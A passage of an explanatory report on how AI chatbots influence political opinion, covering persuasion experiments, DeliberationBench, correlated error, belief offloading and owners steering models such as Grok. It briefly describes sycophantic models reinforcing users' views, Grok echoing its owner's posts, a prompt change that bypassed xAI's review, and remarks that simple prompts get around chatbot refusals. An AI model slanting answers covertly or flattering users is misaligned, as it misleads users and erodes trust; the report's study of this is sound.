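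The last of the four 2026 experiments measured behaviour. Participants had a typed conversation about the charity Save the Children with either the model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. Giving away part of a bonus one has just received is easier than setting up a monthly donation, and typing removed the voice and personal presence that canvassers may depend on. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that AI could replace people who fundraise by text message than that it could replace people who knock on doors.

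### Influence that users did not ask for

In all these experiments, researchers instructed the models to persuade. Participants in the election study knew that the AI would try to change their minds, according to Nature Asia (2025). Most people who open a chatbot want help with a task, and a slant in that help could influence them without their noticing.

For example, people in the Anthropic study that Hullman describes often mistook a model's preference for their own idea. But the study concerned recommendations within a task, and people may give up political convictions less easily.

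Help with writing raises a further concern because a person who accepts a suggested sentence presents its argument as her own, though such help doesn't always change opinions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which she could accept, edit or ignore. Her partner rated the conversation more highly, both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, and neither changed position on the policy. The assistant was designed to improve the conversation rather than to promote a side, so this result provides little reassurance about one designed to persuade.

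Telling people that they are dealing with AI seems to offer little protection against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The voters who knew that a chatbot would try to persuade them still shifted their views.

Suspicion of bias has more effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who held a misconception about economics had three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold. The experiment varied how politically biased the model appeared. ChatGPT was less persuasive when it seemed biased, which made the misconception harder to correct. A warning about bias can make people resist accurate information as well as propaganda, and someone whose writing assistant has a hidden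 slant won't receive a warning.

### DeliberationBench

Changing someone's mind isn't always harmful, since a person who learns what a tax reform contains may have good reason to change their view. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging AI's influence by comparing it with the influence of Fishkin's Deliberative Polls, so that no one has to decide first which opinions are correct.

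One study used 65 policy proposals from four American Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, energy, voting reform and the design of AI chatbots. Each of the 4,088 Americans recruited online was assigned one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

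The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of those who discussed policy said their views had changed. Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the conversations as in the Deliberative Polls. The relationship was statistically significant for both the proposals about chatbots and the other political proposals. It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so merely talking to a chatbot can't explain it.

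The six models had very similar effects. Participants rated some of them quite differently: they found DeepSeek's model accurate and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most measures. But the models' influence did not differ significantly along with these ratings. A user's impression of a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how much it is changing their mind.

The conversations and the polls differed in what happened to disagreement.

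| Change on the 0–10 scale | Deliberative Polls | Conversations with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | About +0.1 |
| Gap between average Democrat and average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 (not significant) |

The wider spread of opinions after the conversations is weak evidence, because the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. A narrower spread does not reliably indicate deliberation either. Goyal and colleagues examined two large online Deliberative Polls, including the international forum on chatbots whose American participants appear in DeliberationBench. Participants' opinions converged on some questions and spread out on others, while opinions consistently converged among people who answered the survey twice without deliberating.

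Goyal and colleagues suggest looking at who changes places with whom. They use a statistic called Kendall's τ (tau), which compares every pair of participants. Leaving ties aside:

τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap order) / all pairs

Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If they end at 4, 5 and 6, their ratings are closer together, but all three pairs have kept their order and τ is 1. If they end at 6, 5 and 4, the spread is the same but τ is −1, because the order has reversed. Compared with the control groups, deliberation lowered τ on 97% of questions in one poll and 93% in the other. Calculating τ for conversations with AI would help researchers tell whether people were reconsidering their views or shifting in parallel.

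### Why matching a Deliberative Poll does not make the influence legitimate

DeliberationBench shows that the models moved average opinion in broadly the same directions as Deliberative Polls, a respected procedure. But two sets of changes can be highly correlated even when one contains a consistent push that the other lacks. Suppose a Deliberative Poll changes support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1, and a chatbot changes it by +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the chatbot has added half a point to support for every proposal. If all three proposals would benefit the company that made the chatbot, the correlation would not reveal this push in the company's favor. The correlation would also be 1 if the chatbot doubled every shift.

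The comparison also uses averages, and the average could move exactly as it had in the poll even if two groups ended up further apart. This matters here because the partisan gap did not shrink.

A Deliberative Poll's claim to legitimacy rests on how participants form their opinions. Organisers select people at random, vet the reading material for balance and bring in experts who disagree. Participants also have to answer people with different interests and experiences. Nobody guarantees any of this in a private conversation with a chatbot. A chatbot that mentioned only the benefits of a carbon tax could produce the same shift towards supporting it as a poll whose participants heard both sides.

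Hewitt and colleagues accept much of this. They regard agreement with the polls as initial evidence that the influence is acceptable, acknowledge that the models may work through quite different mechanisms, and say developers should not train models to match the results. A developer who did so could reproduce the outcomes of deliberation without any of its procedures.

They also point out that the polls are an imperfect standard. Somebody has to choose the experts and the reading material, and results go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. An AI could also be right to push users in the opposite direction from the polls if it had information that the poll's participants lacked. The benchmark is more useful for detecting possible problems than for certifying a model as safe. If a chatbot moved its users against the direction of the polls on questions that affect its maker's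 profits, investigators could start with those questions.

### Sycophancy and reinforced views

Hewitt and colleagues offer sycophancy as one explanation for why the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. A participant in a Deliberative Poll meets people who think she is wrong, whereas a sycophantic model can agree with people on both sides. Users on each side might learn something and still come away with better arguments for the view they started with. The researchers stress that their analysis does not confirm this explanation. Opinion within each party, and among people who began with similar attitudes, still moved in the same direction as in the polls, which would be surprising if the models had only echoed their users.

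The persuasion experiments provide some indirect evidence that chatbots reinforce existing beliefs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that chatbots in the election study could further entrench the views of people who already preferred the candidate, though Vargiu and Nai note that this effect was smaller than the effect on opponents.

An attitude scale detects reinforcement poorly, because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can move up by only 5 points. That person might still become more certain, or less willing to listen to people who disagree. Arguing for an assigned side also isn't sycophancy, even when the user happens to share that view. A direct test must compare an agreeable model with one that challenges people, which neither DeliberationBench nor the studies by Hackenburg and Lin did.

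### From paid surveys to real campaigns

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention, whereas a voter who gets a political message from a chatbot can ignore it. Many people would not want to debate immigration policy for 14 minutes, the median length of a conversation in the first experiments of 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues raised this problem in 2025, citing preliminary work suggesting that the most persuasive conditions may be the hardest to reproduce outside a survey. Their participants did stay longer than they had to, but they had already agreed to take part in a study, and people who would refuse such a conversation may respond differently.

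The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from their first three experiments to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did so, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

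These results count against another sceptical explanation, that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People would be unlikely to keep doing that for months. The results also suggest that a conversation the day before a vote could have several times the effect of one held the previous spring.

Evidence from real elections is another reason to expect small effects. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point and describe AI persuasion as operating on a different scale. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2 to 3 points in the election study measure movement on a support scale, and many of the people who moved would still have voted as they originally intended. Participants also heard from one chatbot at a time, while voters in a campaign hear from both sides, whose messages may partly cancel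 out.

Field research on human persuaders is more favourable to conversation. The 2026 preprint cites field experiments in which long conversations with canvassers durably changed political attitudes, and others in which text messages from volunteers measurably affected voters' behaviour. Conversation can therefore influence people outside a survey, at least when they are willing to talk. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations, but this doesn't show that the conversations are effective.

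A chatbot's reach may affect public opinion more than its persuasiveness. A message that is half as persuasive as another but reaches ten times as many people moves average opinion five times as far. A campaign has to find an audience for its chatbot, whereas general-purpose assistants already have hundreds of millions of weekly users, who start the conversations themselves and may come back every day. The effect of one conversation mostly fades within a year, but experiments with a single conversation can't show whether the effects of daily conversations accumulate or whether people's views stop changing after the first few.

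## What happens when many people rely on the same few models

Many people use chatbots but not for news or politics. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults use a chatbot and about four in ten search for information with one, but only 13% get news from one. A quarter or fewer use chatbots for medical advice, and one in ten use them for emotional support. Estimates of AI's effect on public opinion depend heavily on which of these groups they count.

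### Who gets political information from AI

Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across dozens of countries, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Use is highest in the youngest age group (17%, compared with 5% in the oldest) and among people who already follow the news closely. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news, so for most users a chatbot is one source among several.

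Britain has more specific figures on voting. Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen (2026), in *How AI is shaping elections*, asked 2,137 UK adults where they get political information. About 20% named chatbots, and 25% named the AI summaries at the top of search results. Only 4.5% had used AI to help them decide how to vote, though 14% were open to doing so. These figures may be too high for the country as a whole, because 93% of the respondents had used a chatbot. A representative survey around the 2024 election, described in AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, found that 13% of eligible voters had asked chatbots for information relevant to their choice. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

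People can also get information from AI without opening a chatbot. Six in ten Americans read AI summaries in search engines, according to Gottfried and colleagues, while 44% use ChatGPT.

Most political use of chatbots is practical. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 4.3 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025. Political content appeared in 3.9% of them, under a broad definition that included help with government forms. Users asked for information, drafts and summaries far more often than they stated an opinion. The users had agreed to share these conversations or had posted them, so the 3.9% may not hold for private use. But OpenAI reported about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. If only 1% were political, that would be 180 million a week.

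A few companies supply most of these answers. The table compares two estimates based on data from the analytics firm Similarweb. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) gives shares of web browser visits, and *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) gives shares that include mobile apps.

| Assistant | Browser visits, September 2026 | Browser and app visits, July–September 2026 |
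|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Grok | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Copilot | 1.5% | – |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Both columns count visits, not people, and exclude AI built into other products, such as Copilot in Microsoft Office or Google's search summaries. The size of ChatGPT's lead differs between the columns, but in both, three companies receive more than 90% of visits.

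### Adding up small effects

A rough estimate of how far a chatbot moves average opinion multiplies three numbers:

change in average opinion = reach × average shift × share that persists

If 40% of a population uses a chatbot that moves each user's opinion by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and half of that shift lasts, the population's average opinion moves by 40% × 3 × ½ = 0.6 points.

This calculation is only an illustration, and its inputs are generous. The 40% matches the share of Americans who search for information with chatbots, many of whom may never ask about a particular election. Three points is the top of the range in the 2024 presidential experiment. Researchers in that experiment had told the models to persuade, and only about a third of the effect remained after a month. Replacing the 40% with the 13% who get news from chatbots lowers the result to 0.2 points, and using the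 4.5% of the British sample who used AI to help choose a candidate lowers it to less than 0.1.

The formula could also underestimate the effect. It counts a single conversation, although many people use chatbots every day, and it leaves out what users pass on to non-users. The average shift may be several times larger on a question that voters have hardly thought about.

Whether such shifts add up depends on their direction. If half the users move up by 3 points and half move down by 3, the average stays where it was:

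(20% × 3 × ½) − (20% × 3 × ½) = 0

A sycophantic chatbot could make people on each side surer of their own views. The average in opinion polls would not change even as the public moved apart, because the opposing shifts would cancel out. But if one model gives all its users the same slant, the shifts don't cancel, and the average moves by the full 0.6 points.

Competition between companies can cancel some of this. Suppose each company's model has a slant of about the same size, and its direction has nothing to do with the direction of the others. The typical net slant is then:

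slant of one model × √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one company's share of use. With ten equal companies, the square root is 0.32, so about two thirds of the slant cancels and the 0.6 points typically shrinks to 0.2. The square root is 0.63 with the browser shares in the table, which leaves about 0.4 points, and 0.82 with the shares that include apps, which leaves about 0.5. The seven assistants on the market therefore cancel much less of the slant than seven equal ones would, and they cancel none of it if the models lean the same way.

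### When better advice makes a majority worse

A shared source can also damage a group's decision without any slant. The clearest way to see this is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and one is right.
- Each voter is more likely than not to be right.
- Voters make their mistakes independently.
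- Everyone votes for the answer they believe, and the majority wins.

Under these conditions, a large group is far more reliable than any of its members. Suppose 1,001 people vote on whether limiting holiday lets would lower rents, and each is right 55% of the time. On average, 551 of them will be right, and a majority needs 501. The number who are right typically varies by √(1,001 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 16 votes (one standard deviation). The average is about three standard deviations above the 501 needed, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

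Now suppose everyone asks the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, and votes as it suggests. Each voter's accuracy rises from 55% to 80%. But the voters are now right or wrong together, so the majority is also right 80% of the time. Its risk of error has risen from less than one in a thousand to one in five.

It takes far fewer followers than that to do damage. If only 100 people follow the chatbot and the other 901 still judge for themselves, there are two cases:

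1. The chatbot is right (80% of the time). Its 100 followers join about 496 others who are right, and the majority is almost certain to be right.
2. The chatbot is wrong (20% of the time). The other 901 voters now have to supply all 501 correct votes. On average they supply 496, and they reach 501 about 37% of the time.

The majority is therefore right 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.37 ≈ 87% of the time. The same calculation gives these results for other numbers of followers:

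| People who follow the chatbot | Average accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 56% | 98.6% |
| 100 | 57% | 87% |
| 200 | 60% | 80% |
| 1,001 | 80% | 80% |

With 200 followers, the chatbot's advice already decides the outcome, because the margin among the independent voters is too small to overcome a bloc of that size. This is an example of correlated error. In 2021, the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan described a related problem, "algorithmic monoculture", which Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno apply to AI advice. When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, society can end up worse off even though the algorithm makes each of them more accurate.

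But the 99.9% is an unrealistic starting point. Voters have never been independent, since they read the same newspapers and talk to one another. They may also be wrong more often than right. If each of the 1,001 voters were right only 45% of the time, the majority would be right about once in 1,400 votes if they voted independently, and 80% of the time if they followed the chatbot. People also don't copy a chatbot's answer every time. And many political questions have no right answer, so the theorem covers only their factual parts, such as the effect on rents.

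Having several chatbots helps if people spread out among them. Suppose voters divide equally among three chatbots that are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. The majority is right whenever at least two of the three chatbots are, which happens 90% of the time. With five chatbots, it is right 94% of the time. But if voters were split in proportion to the browser visits in the table, 56% would follow ChatGPT. The answers from the other six chatbots would then make no difference, and the majority would be right only 80% of the time.

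### How alike the models are

Adding chatbots also helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose the three equal chatbots rely on the same material and give the same answer on half of all questions, and err independently on the other half. The majority's accuracy then falls from 90% to 85%.

Models from different companies are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because companies train them on much of the same public text and then refine them with similar methods. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say these methods make opinion more uniform by rewarding answers that satisfy users and filtering out others. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research suggesting that the same training may reduce people's varied preferences to a narrower range of responses. Separate products can also depend on a single tool. For example, an independent writer of Community Notes used X's Grok to search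 for evidence.

Models from different companies have also behaved alike in experiments. In DeliberationBench, they moved people's policy views in similar ways. Their comments on US regulations mostly matched those of government and industry, and their summaries underrepresented minority opinions.

Two accurate models will agree on most facts, so similar answers aren't necessarily a problem. The six models in DeliberationBench may have had similar effects partly because they supplied the same correct information about the policies. The reliability of a majority vote depends on how often models are wrong together. If two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, both will be wrong on 4% of the questions if their errors are independent, and on 20% if they share all their errors. Testers can count these joint errors to see how much protection a second opinion gives. The experiments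 above measured influence, viewpoint and the quality of summaries, so they provide only indirect evidence about shared factual errors.

Asking a second chatbot may be a weaker check than it seems. If both models learned a mistake from the same source, the second answer adds no evidence that the first is correct, though a user who gets the same answer twice will reasonably feel more confident.

### Fewer ideas

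A group can also end up with fewer different ideas even though each member has more. Suppose ten councillors each think of three ways to reduce traffic, giving the council 20 different proposals. With a chatbot, each might think of five, but if most of the lists contain the same suggestions, the council could end up with only 12.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite three controlled studies of ideas, stories and other creative work. When people used generative AI, their individual results were often better or more novel, but different people's results became more alike. Outside the laboratory, petitions on Change.org also became more alike after the site offered an AI writing tool. Words that language models use unusually often have also spread into academic writing and podcasts. This shows that people pick up vocabulary from models, but not that they adopt opinions from them.

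Variety matters most when a group is still looking for options. A council can't vote for a bus lane that nobody has proposed. Once the group has its options, a shared understanding of what each would cost usually helps.

Relying on the same few models won't necessarily narrow the range of people's ideas. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect the effect to depend on several things researchers can measure, including how similar the models' outputs are, how much the models personalise them, how varied people's questions are, and how closely people follow the advice. Some people distrust algorithms and ignore their advice, which also preserves variety.

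### Belief offloading and loss of practice

The followers in the voting example had handed their judgement to a chatbot completely. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* sets out three conditions that separate this from looking something up:

1. **Uptake.** The person comes to the belief because of what the AI wrote, including how it framed the question.
2. **Formation.** The person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
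3. **Integration.** The belief lasts, and it continues to guide the person in other situations.

A resident who asks a chatbot when a consultation closes is only looking up a fact. But if she asks whether the holiday-let rules are fair, adopts the chatbot's view, writes to her councillor and still judges housing policies by that view a year later, she meets all three conditions. She meets them even if she sincerely thinks of the belief as her own, because they concern where it came from, not how it feels.

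The third condition matters because beliefs depend on one another. Someone who adopts the view that landlords respond mainly to taxes may then change her mind about rent control and new building without asking a chatbot about either. The paper also points out that when most users rely on a few models, an update to one of them could move many people's beliefs in the same direction at once. These claims are conceptual, and the paper reports no data on how often offloading happens. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge a similar gap in the evidence on health, legal and financial advice, since most of the studies they cite measure whether people consult AI or would be willing to, not whether they follow its advice.

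There is better evidence on how using AI affects people's effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

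That gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who got fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems right, which removed many weak participants from the control group but few from the AI group, where the assistant could supply the answers. A second experiment fixed this with a test before the AI became available. Its results, from 585 people, were more modest:

| Group | Solved without AI | Skipped |
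|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI (everyone) | 71% | 10% |
| – used it mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| – used it for hints | 76% | 5% |
| – did not use it | 89% | 7% |

The drop from 77% to 71% was statistically significant, but the overall rise in skipping was not. The damage seems to be concentrated among the 61% of the AI group who asked for answers. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who ignored it did better than people who never had it, which suggests that more capable or determined people made different choices. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse and gave up more often after losing the AI.

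These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some may have lost patience when the help was removed. Performance on fraction problems does not show how well people would judge a budget or a candidate after years of asking chatbots. The experiments do make it more plausible that people practise less when an answer is available at once, which is one part of the concern. They also suggest that asking for hints could reduce the harm, since people who did this performed about as well as people without AI.

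Loss of practice would make correlated error worse over time. In the voting example, the 901 people who judged for themselves remained right 55% of the time. If their accuracy fell to 52%, because they had less practice or fewer independent articles to read, they would rarely outvote the followers when the chatbot was wrong.

### When models learn from text they have shaped

Language models learn from what people write, and people increasingly write with their help or after reading their answers. Text that one generation of models wrote or influenced can therefore become training data for the next.

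Researchers study two versions of this loop. In "model collapse", developers train models on the output of earlier models, and the new models gradually lose information about the original human text, especially its rarer parts. Developers can limit this by keeping older text, filtering out AI-written material and paying people to write more. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry about a loop in which people pass on a model's opinions in their own writing. If a woman adopts a chatbot's opinion and then writes an article without any AI, a filter will correctly classify the article as human and leave it in the training data, even though her opinion came from the chatbot.

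A simple model shows how this loop could shift opinion. Suppose each new chatbot reproduces the average opinion in its training text and adds a slant of 5 points. People then move a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's position, or 1 point, before the next chatbot starts from the new average and adds the same slant. After ten generations, opinion has moved 10 points, although the chatbot was never more than 5 points away from its users.

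Outside evidence limits the drift. Suppose that in each generation people also move a tenth of the way back towards what they see for themselves, such as rents or hospital waiting times. The drift then slows and never exceeds 10 points, because at that distance the evidence moves people back by 1 point per generation, which cancels the 1 point added by the chatbot. If they move half of the way back each time, the limit is 2 points.

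The developers might notice the slant after ten generations and remove it. Without outside evidence, opinion would still stay 10 points from where it began, because each new chatbot learns from people who already hold the shifted view. This is lock-in, in which a belief outlasts its original cause because the sources that might correct it now contain it too. If outside evidence closed a tenth of the gap each generation, about half the gap would be gone after seven generations. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that lock-in depends less on the size of the slant than on how much contact people keep with evidence that AI hasn't shaped. That contact is likely to be weakest on moral questions and distant events.

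Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, argues that lock-in would also undermine attempts to make AI follow human values. Developers who want a model to match what people want have to assume that people formed those wants at least partly without the model's influence, or else they are aligning the model with itself. Wihbey adds that models learn from the past, while democracy often depends on people expressing needs and preferences that nobody has yet recorded. He offers both points as arguments about what could happen, without measurements.

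There is little direct evidence for lasting lock-in. The spread of AI vocabulary into speech shows that one link in the loop exists, and studies of creative work show that AI can make human output more uniform. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say the next step, in which this more uniform output trains the systems that helped produce it, has not been studied. He et al. also expect society to amplify hidden influences in AI development, but think early intervention could reverse the results.

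Some evidence suggests that chatbots' influence is limited. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months after a single conversation, most of its effect had faded, although daily use might have a more lasting effect. Zu found that American chatbot users expressed more opinions, stronger emotions and more extreme positions just after the Associated Press called the 2024 election for Donald Trump than just before, while users in other countries showed no comparable change. The news changed what people brought to the chatbot, so the chatbot was not their only source of information.

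No company has locked in its users. ChatGPT's share of browser visits fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026, while Gemini's nearly doubled and Claude's roughly quadrupled. Infobae links part of Claude's growth to its advertising and to its maker's public refusal to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) also reports a brief rise in Claude's share of clicks to other websites during a "QuitGPT" wave. People can therefore punish a company they distrust by switching models, but this protects public belief only if the new model has different faults from the old one.

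### When a shared source helps

A widely used source can also make a population better informed. AISI tested this with 2,858 people in the UK, who rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the claims again. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell almost exactly as much among chatbot users as among search engine users. This held even when the researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive.

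The result is evidence against the fear that chatbots generally mislead people who look up political facts. AISI acknowledges limits, including short sessions in a single country. The chatbots were Claude, GPT-4 and Mistral, according to the full paper, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), and newer models may behave differently. An average gain in knowledge also doesn't show whether errors were correlated, that is, whether people who used the same chatbot were left with the same mistakes. But even a chatbot with correlated errors may improve the majority's judgement if many voters would otherwise get a false story from social media.

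Personalisation could make answers more varied. A nurse and a small employer who ask about a pension reform may receive different facts and raise different points in a debate. AI can also give people advice they couldn't otherwise afford or suggest options they hadn't considered. The group as a whole learns more when the model selects facts that matter to each person's situation. If the model instead adjusts its conclusions to what each person already believes, the answers become more varied but less accurate.

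Concentrated media existed before AI, too. Wihbey recalls that twentieth-century scholars worried about centralised broadcasting, and that critical theorists feared radio and television would let companies and governments indoctrinate the public. The supply of information is less concentrated in a country where 10% of people use several chatbots each week alongside other news sources than in one where all citizens watch the same evening news.

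Slanted information can be harder to detect when it comes from a chatbot than from a broadcaster. A broadcaster's rivals could watch its programmes and object the next day. Most chatbot conversations are private, and answers can vary with the user and the wording of the question, so competitors and journalists can't easily see what the public has been told. Many users also don't regularly check the sources. In 27 countries, 9% of people used chatbots for news but only 4% said they often or always clicked through to the original source, according to the Reuters Institute. However, a researcher can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times and count the answers, which nobody could do with the millions of doctors, teachers and neighbours people used to ask.

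## Who can steer what the models say

When many people rely on the same few models, anyone who can change those models' answers can influence all of their users at once. Developers have the most direct access, but owners can give them orders, and governments can regulate AI companies or stop buying from them. Advertisers may gain influence as companies come to depend on their money. Outsiders can plant material where a model will find it, or use models to pose as many different people.

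### A developer's points of control

A developer can change a chatbot's answers at several points:

- **Training data.** The developer decides which documents the model learns from and which ones to filter out.
- **Feedback.** The developer writes the guidelines that tell raters which answers to reward.
- **Written rules.** Many developers write a "constitution" or "model spec" that sets out how the model should behave, and train the model to follow it.
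- **Hidden instructions.** A system prompt is text that the company places ahead of each conversation, usually out of the user's sight.
- **Sources and memory.** An answer also depends on what the chatbot searches for, which websites it can open and what it has stored about the user.

Changing the data, the feedback or the written rules usually means training the model again, but an employee can edit a system prompt in minutes, and the new text affects every conversation. Outsiders can read it only if the company publishes it or someone extracts it. When researchers queried the chatbot Grok through its developer interface in 2026, each request contained about 1,240 extra tokens that they could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats*. The hidden text may have been harmless, such as instructions for using a search tool, but the researchers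 couldn't check.

### Grok and its owner

The best-documented cases of interference concern Grok, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). The table lists incidents from The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants*.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A system prompt stopped Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation | xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee and removed the instruction |
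| May 2025 | Grok raised "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions | xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and reversed it |
| July 2025 | Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler" | xAI removed content |
| Late 2025 | Grok ranked Musk above Isaac Newton and Jesus | Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" for some of the answers |
| August 2026 | Grok repeated false and violent statements about Musk that users had written in their own profiles | X deleted posts and banned accounts |

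None of this proves that Musk ordered a change, and in the last case outsiders turned Grok against him. But the May incident shows how few people it takes to redirect a chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes. The company promised stricter reviews, round-the-clock monitoring and public system prompts.

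Public scrutiny worked quickly in May because the interference was crude. Grok brought up South Africa in reply to a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player. Reporters documented the pattern the day it began, and xAI explained itself within two days.

The February change was harder to detect and lasted longer. In tests that April, Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed again. The Decoder infers that the company may have used other methods, such as further training. When someone called for openness about those methods too, an xAI engineer replied "Good point". Publishing the system prompt therefore reveals only one of the ways a company can steer what a model says.

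In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison found that Grok sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) treats this discovery as more revealing than Grok's antisemitic posts. Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this behavior. If he was right, a model that has learned who owns it can pass the owner's opinions on to users without anyone ordering it to.

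Musk's control over Grok is far from complete. In March 2025, while Musk was working for Trump, Grok favoured the Democrats when asked about the economy, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Determines Which Political Party Has Performed Better*. The Strategist's *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation* describes a familiar scene on X in which Grok gives a mainstream answer with citations and users accuse it of bias.

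An owner can also try to change the sources that models use. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Musk promoted it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. It copied many Wikipedia articles almost unchanged. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text. Researchers at Cornell Tech found that, compared with Wikipedia, it cited more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that ChatGPT, made by xAI's rival OpenAI, had cited Grokipedia in several answers.

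People who distrust Musk can choose a different chatbot, but a chatbot's brand is becoming a less reliable guide to whose model it uses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that Musk announced in October 2026 that Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 alongside other companies' image and music models. A user could switch brands and still get answers from the same model, or stay with one brand while the model behind it changes.

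### Measuring political slant

Tests of political slant disagree widely, even about the same company's models. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races in 2026 and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

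Convovo reached the models through an API, the connection developers use to build a model into their own products. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what ChatGPT's users see. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get around the refusals.

Researchers at Princeton tested what ChatGPT users see. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports preliminary results from 160 users in five states with close Senate races. Just before the November midterms, the same questions were put to ChatGPT through each user's own account, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

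When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. With memory on, its answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point. An answer with memory was at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time, so most of the large differences were random variation. Like sycophancy, such a slant can move the two parties' supporters further apart without changing the national average.

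CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports a larger slant that memory doesn't explain. Answers to a set of news questions, asked both before and after the election, averaged about −0.9, which is on the Democratic side. But the language models that judged the answers may have leanings of their own, and an accurate account of an event can also favour one side.

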